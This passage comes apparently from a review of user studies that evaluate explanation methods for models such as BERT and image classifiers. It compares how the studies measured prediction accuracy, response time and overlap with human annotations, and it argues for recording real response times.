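The other 400 workers saw words from texts that BERT had mislabelled. A faithful explanation should lead people towards BERT's wrong label, which would lower their score. Workers shown five words from news articles found the true topic 50 per cent of the time when the words came from integrated gradients, and at most 29 per cent of the time with any other method. With integrated gradients, then, they can have chosen BERT's label at most half the time. A low score doesn't prove that workers followed BERT, because they could also answer "I don't know". Counting how often they chose BERT's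 label would have shown whether they did.

### Response time and overlap in the same experiments

The four studies provide little evidence on whether the two cheaper measures track prediction accuracy.

| Study | Response time | Overlap with human annotations |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* | Only a median for the whole session, 12 minutes 18 seconds | Not measured |
| Colin and colleagues | Not reported | Not measured |
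| Rawshan and colleagues | Only an average for the whole session, 51 minutes; times for each strategy are simulated | Not measured |
| Lu and colleagues | Only an average for the whole session of 100 tasks, about 18 minutes; workers who took under 2 minutes were excluded | Taken from earlier work; roughly agreed with workers' accuracy |

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured both overlap and prediction. They showed heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation to 166 graduates in information or communication technology and asked them, among other things, to estimate how accurate an image classifier was. They also calculated several automatic scores, including overlap with boxes that people had drawn around the objects.

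The best method depended on the measure. Grad-CAM helped people most, guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores, and people's trust and satisfaction didn't differ between methods. Some automatic scores were associated with how well people predicted the classifier's accuracy, but often in a direction the researchers found counterintuitive.

None of the four studies in the table compares how long people took on each answer with whether they predicted the model correctly. The simulated times in *Rules or Weights?* can't replace measured times, because Rawshan and colleagues assumed that reading an item takes one second and a mental calculation takes two. Recording real times would add almost nothing to the cost of an online experiment and would show whether the people who answer fastest are also the ones who can predict the model.
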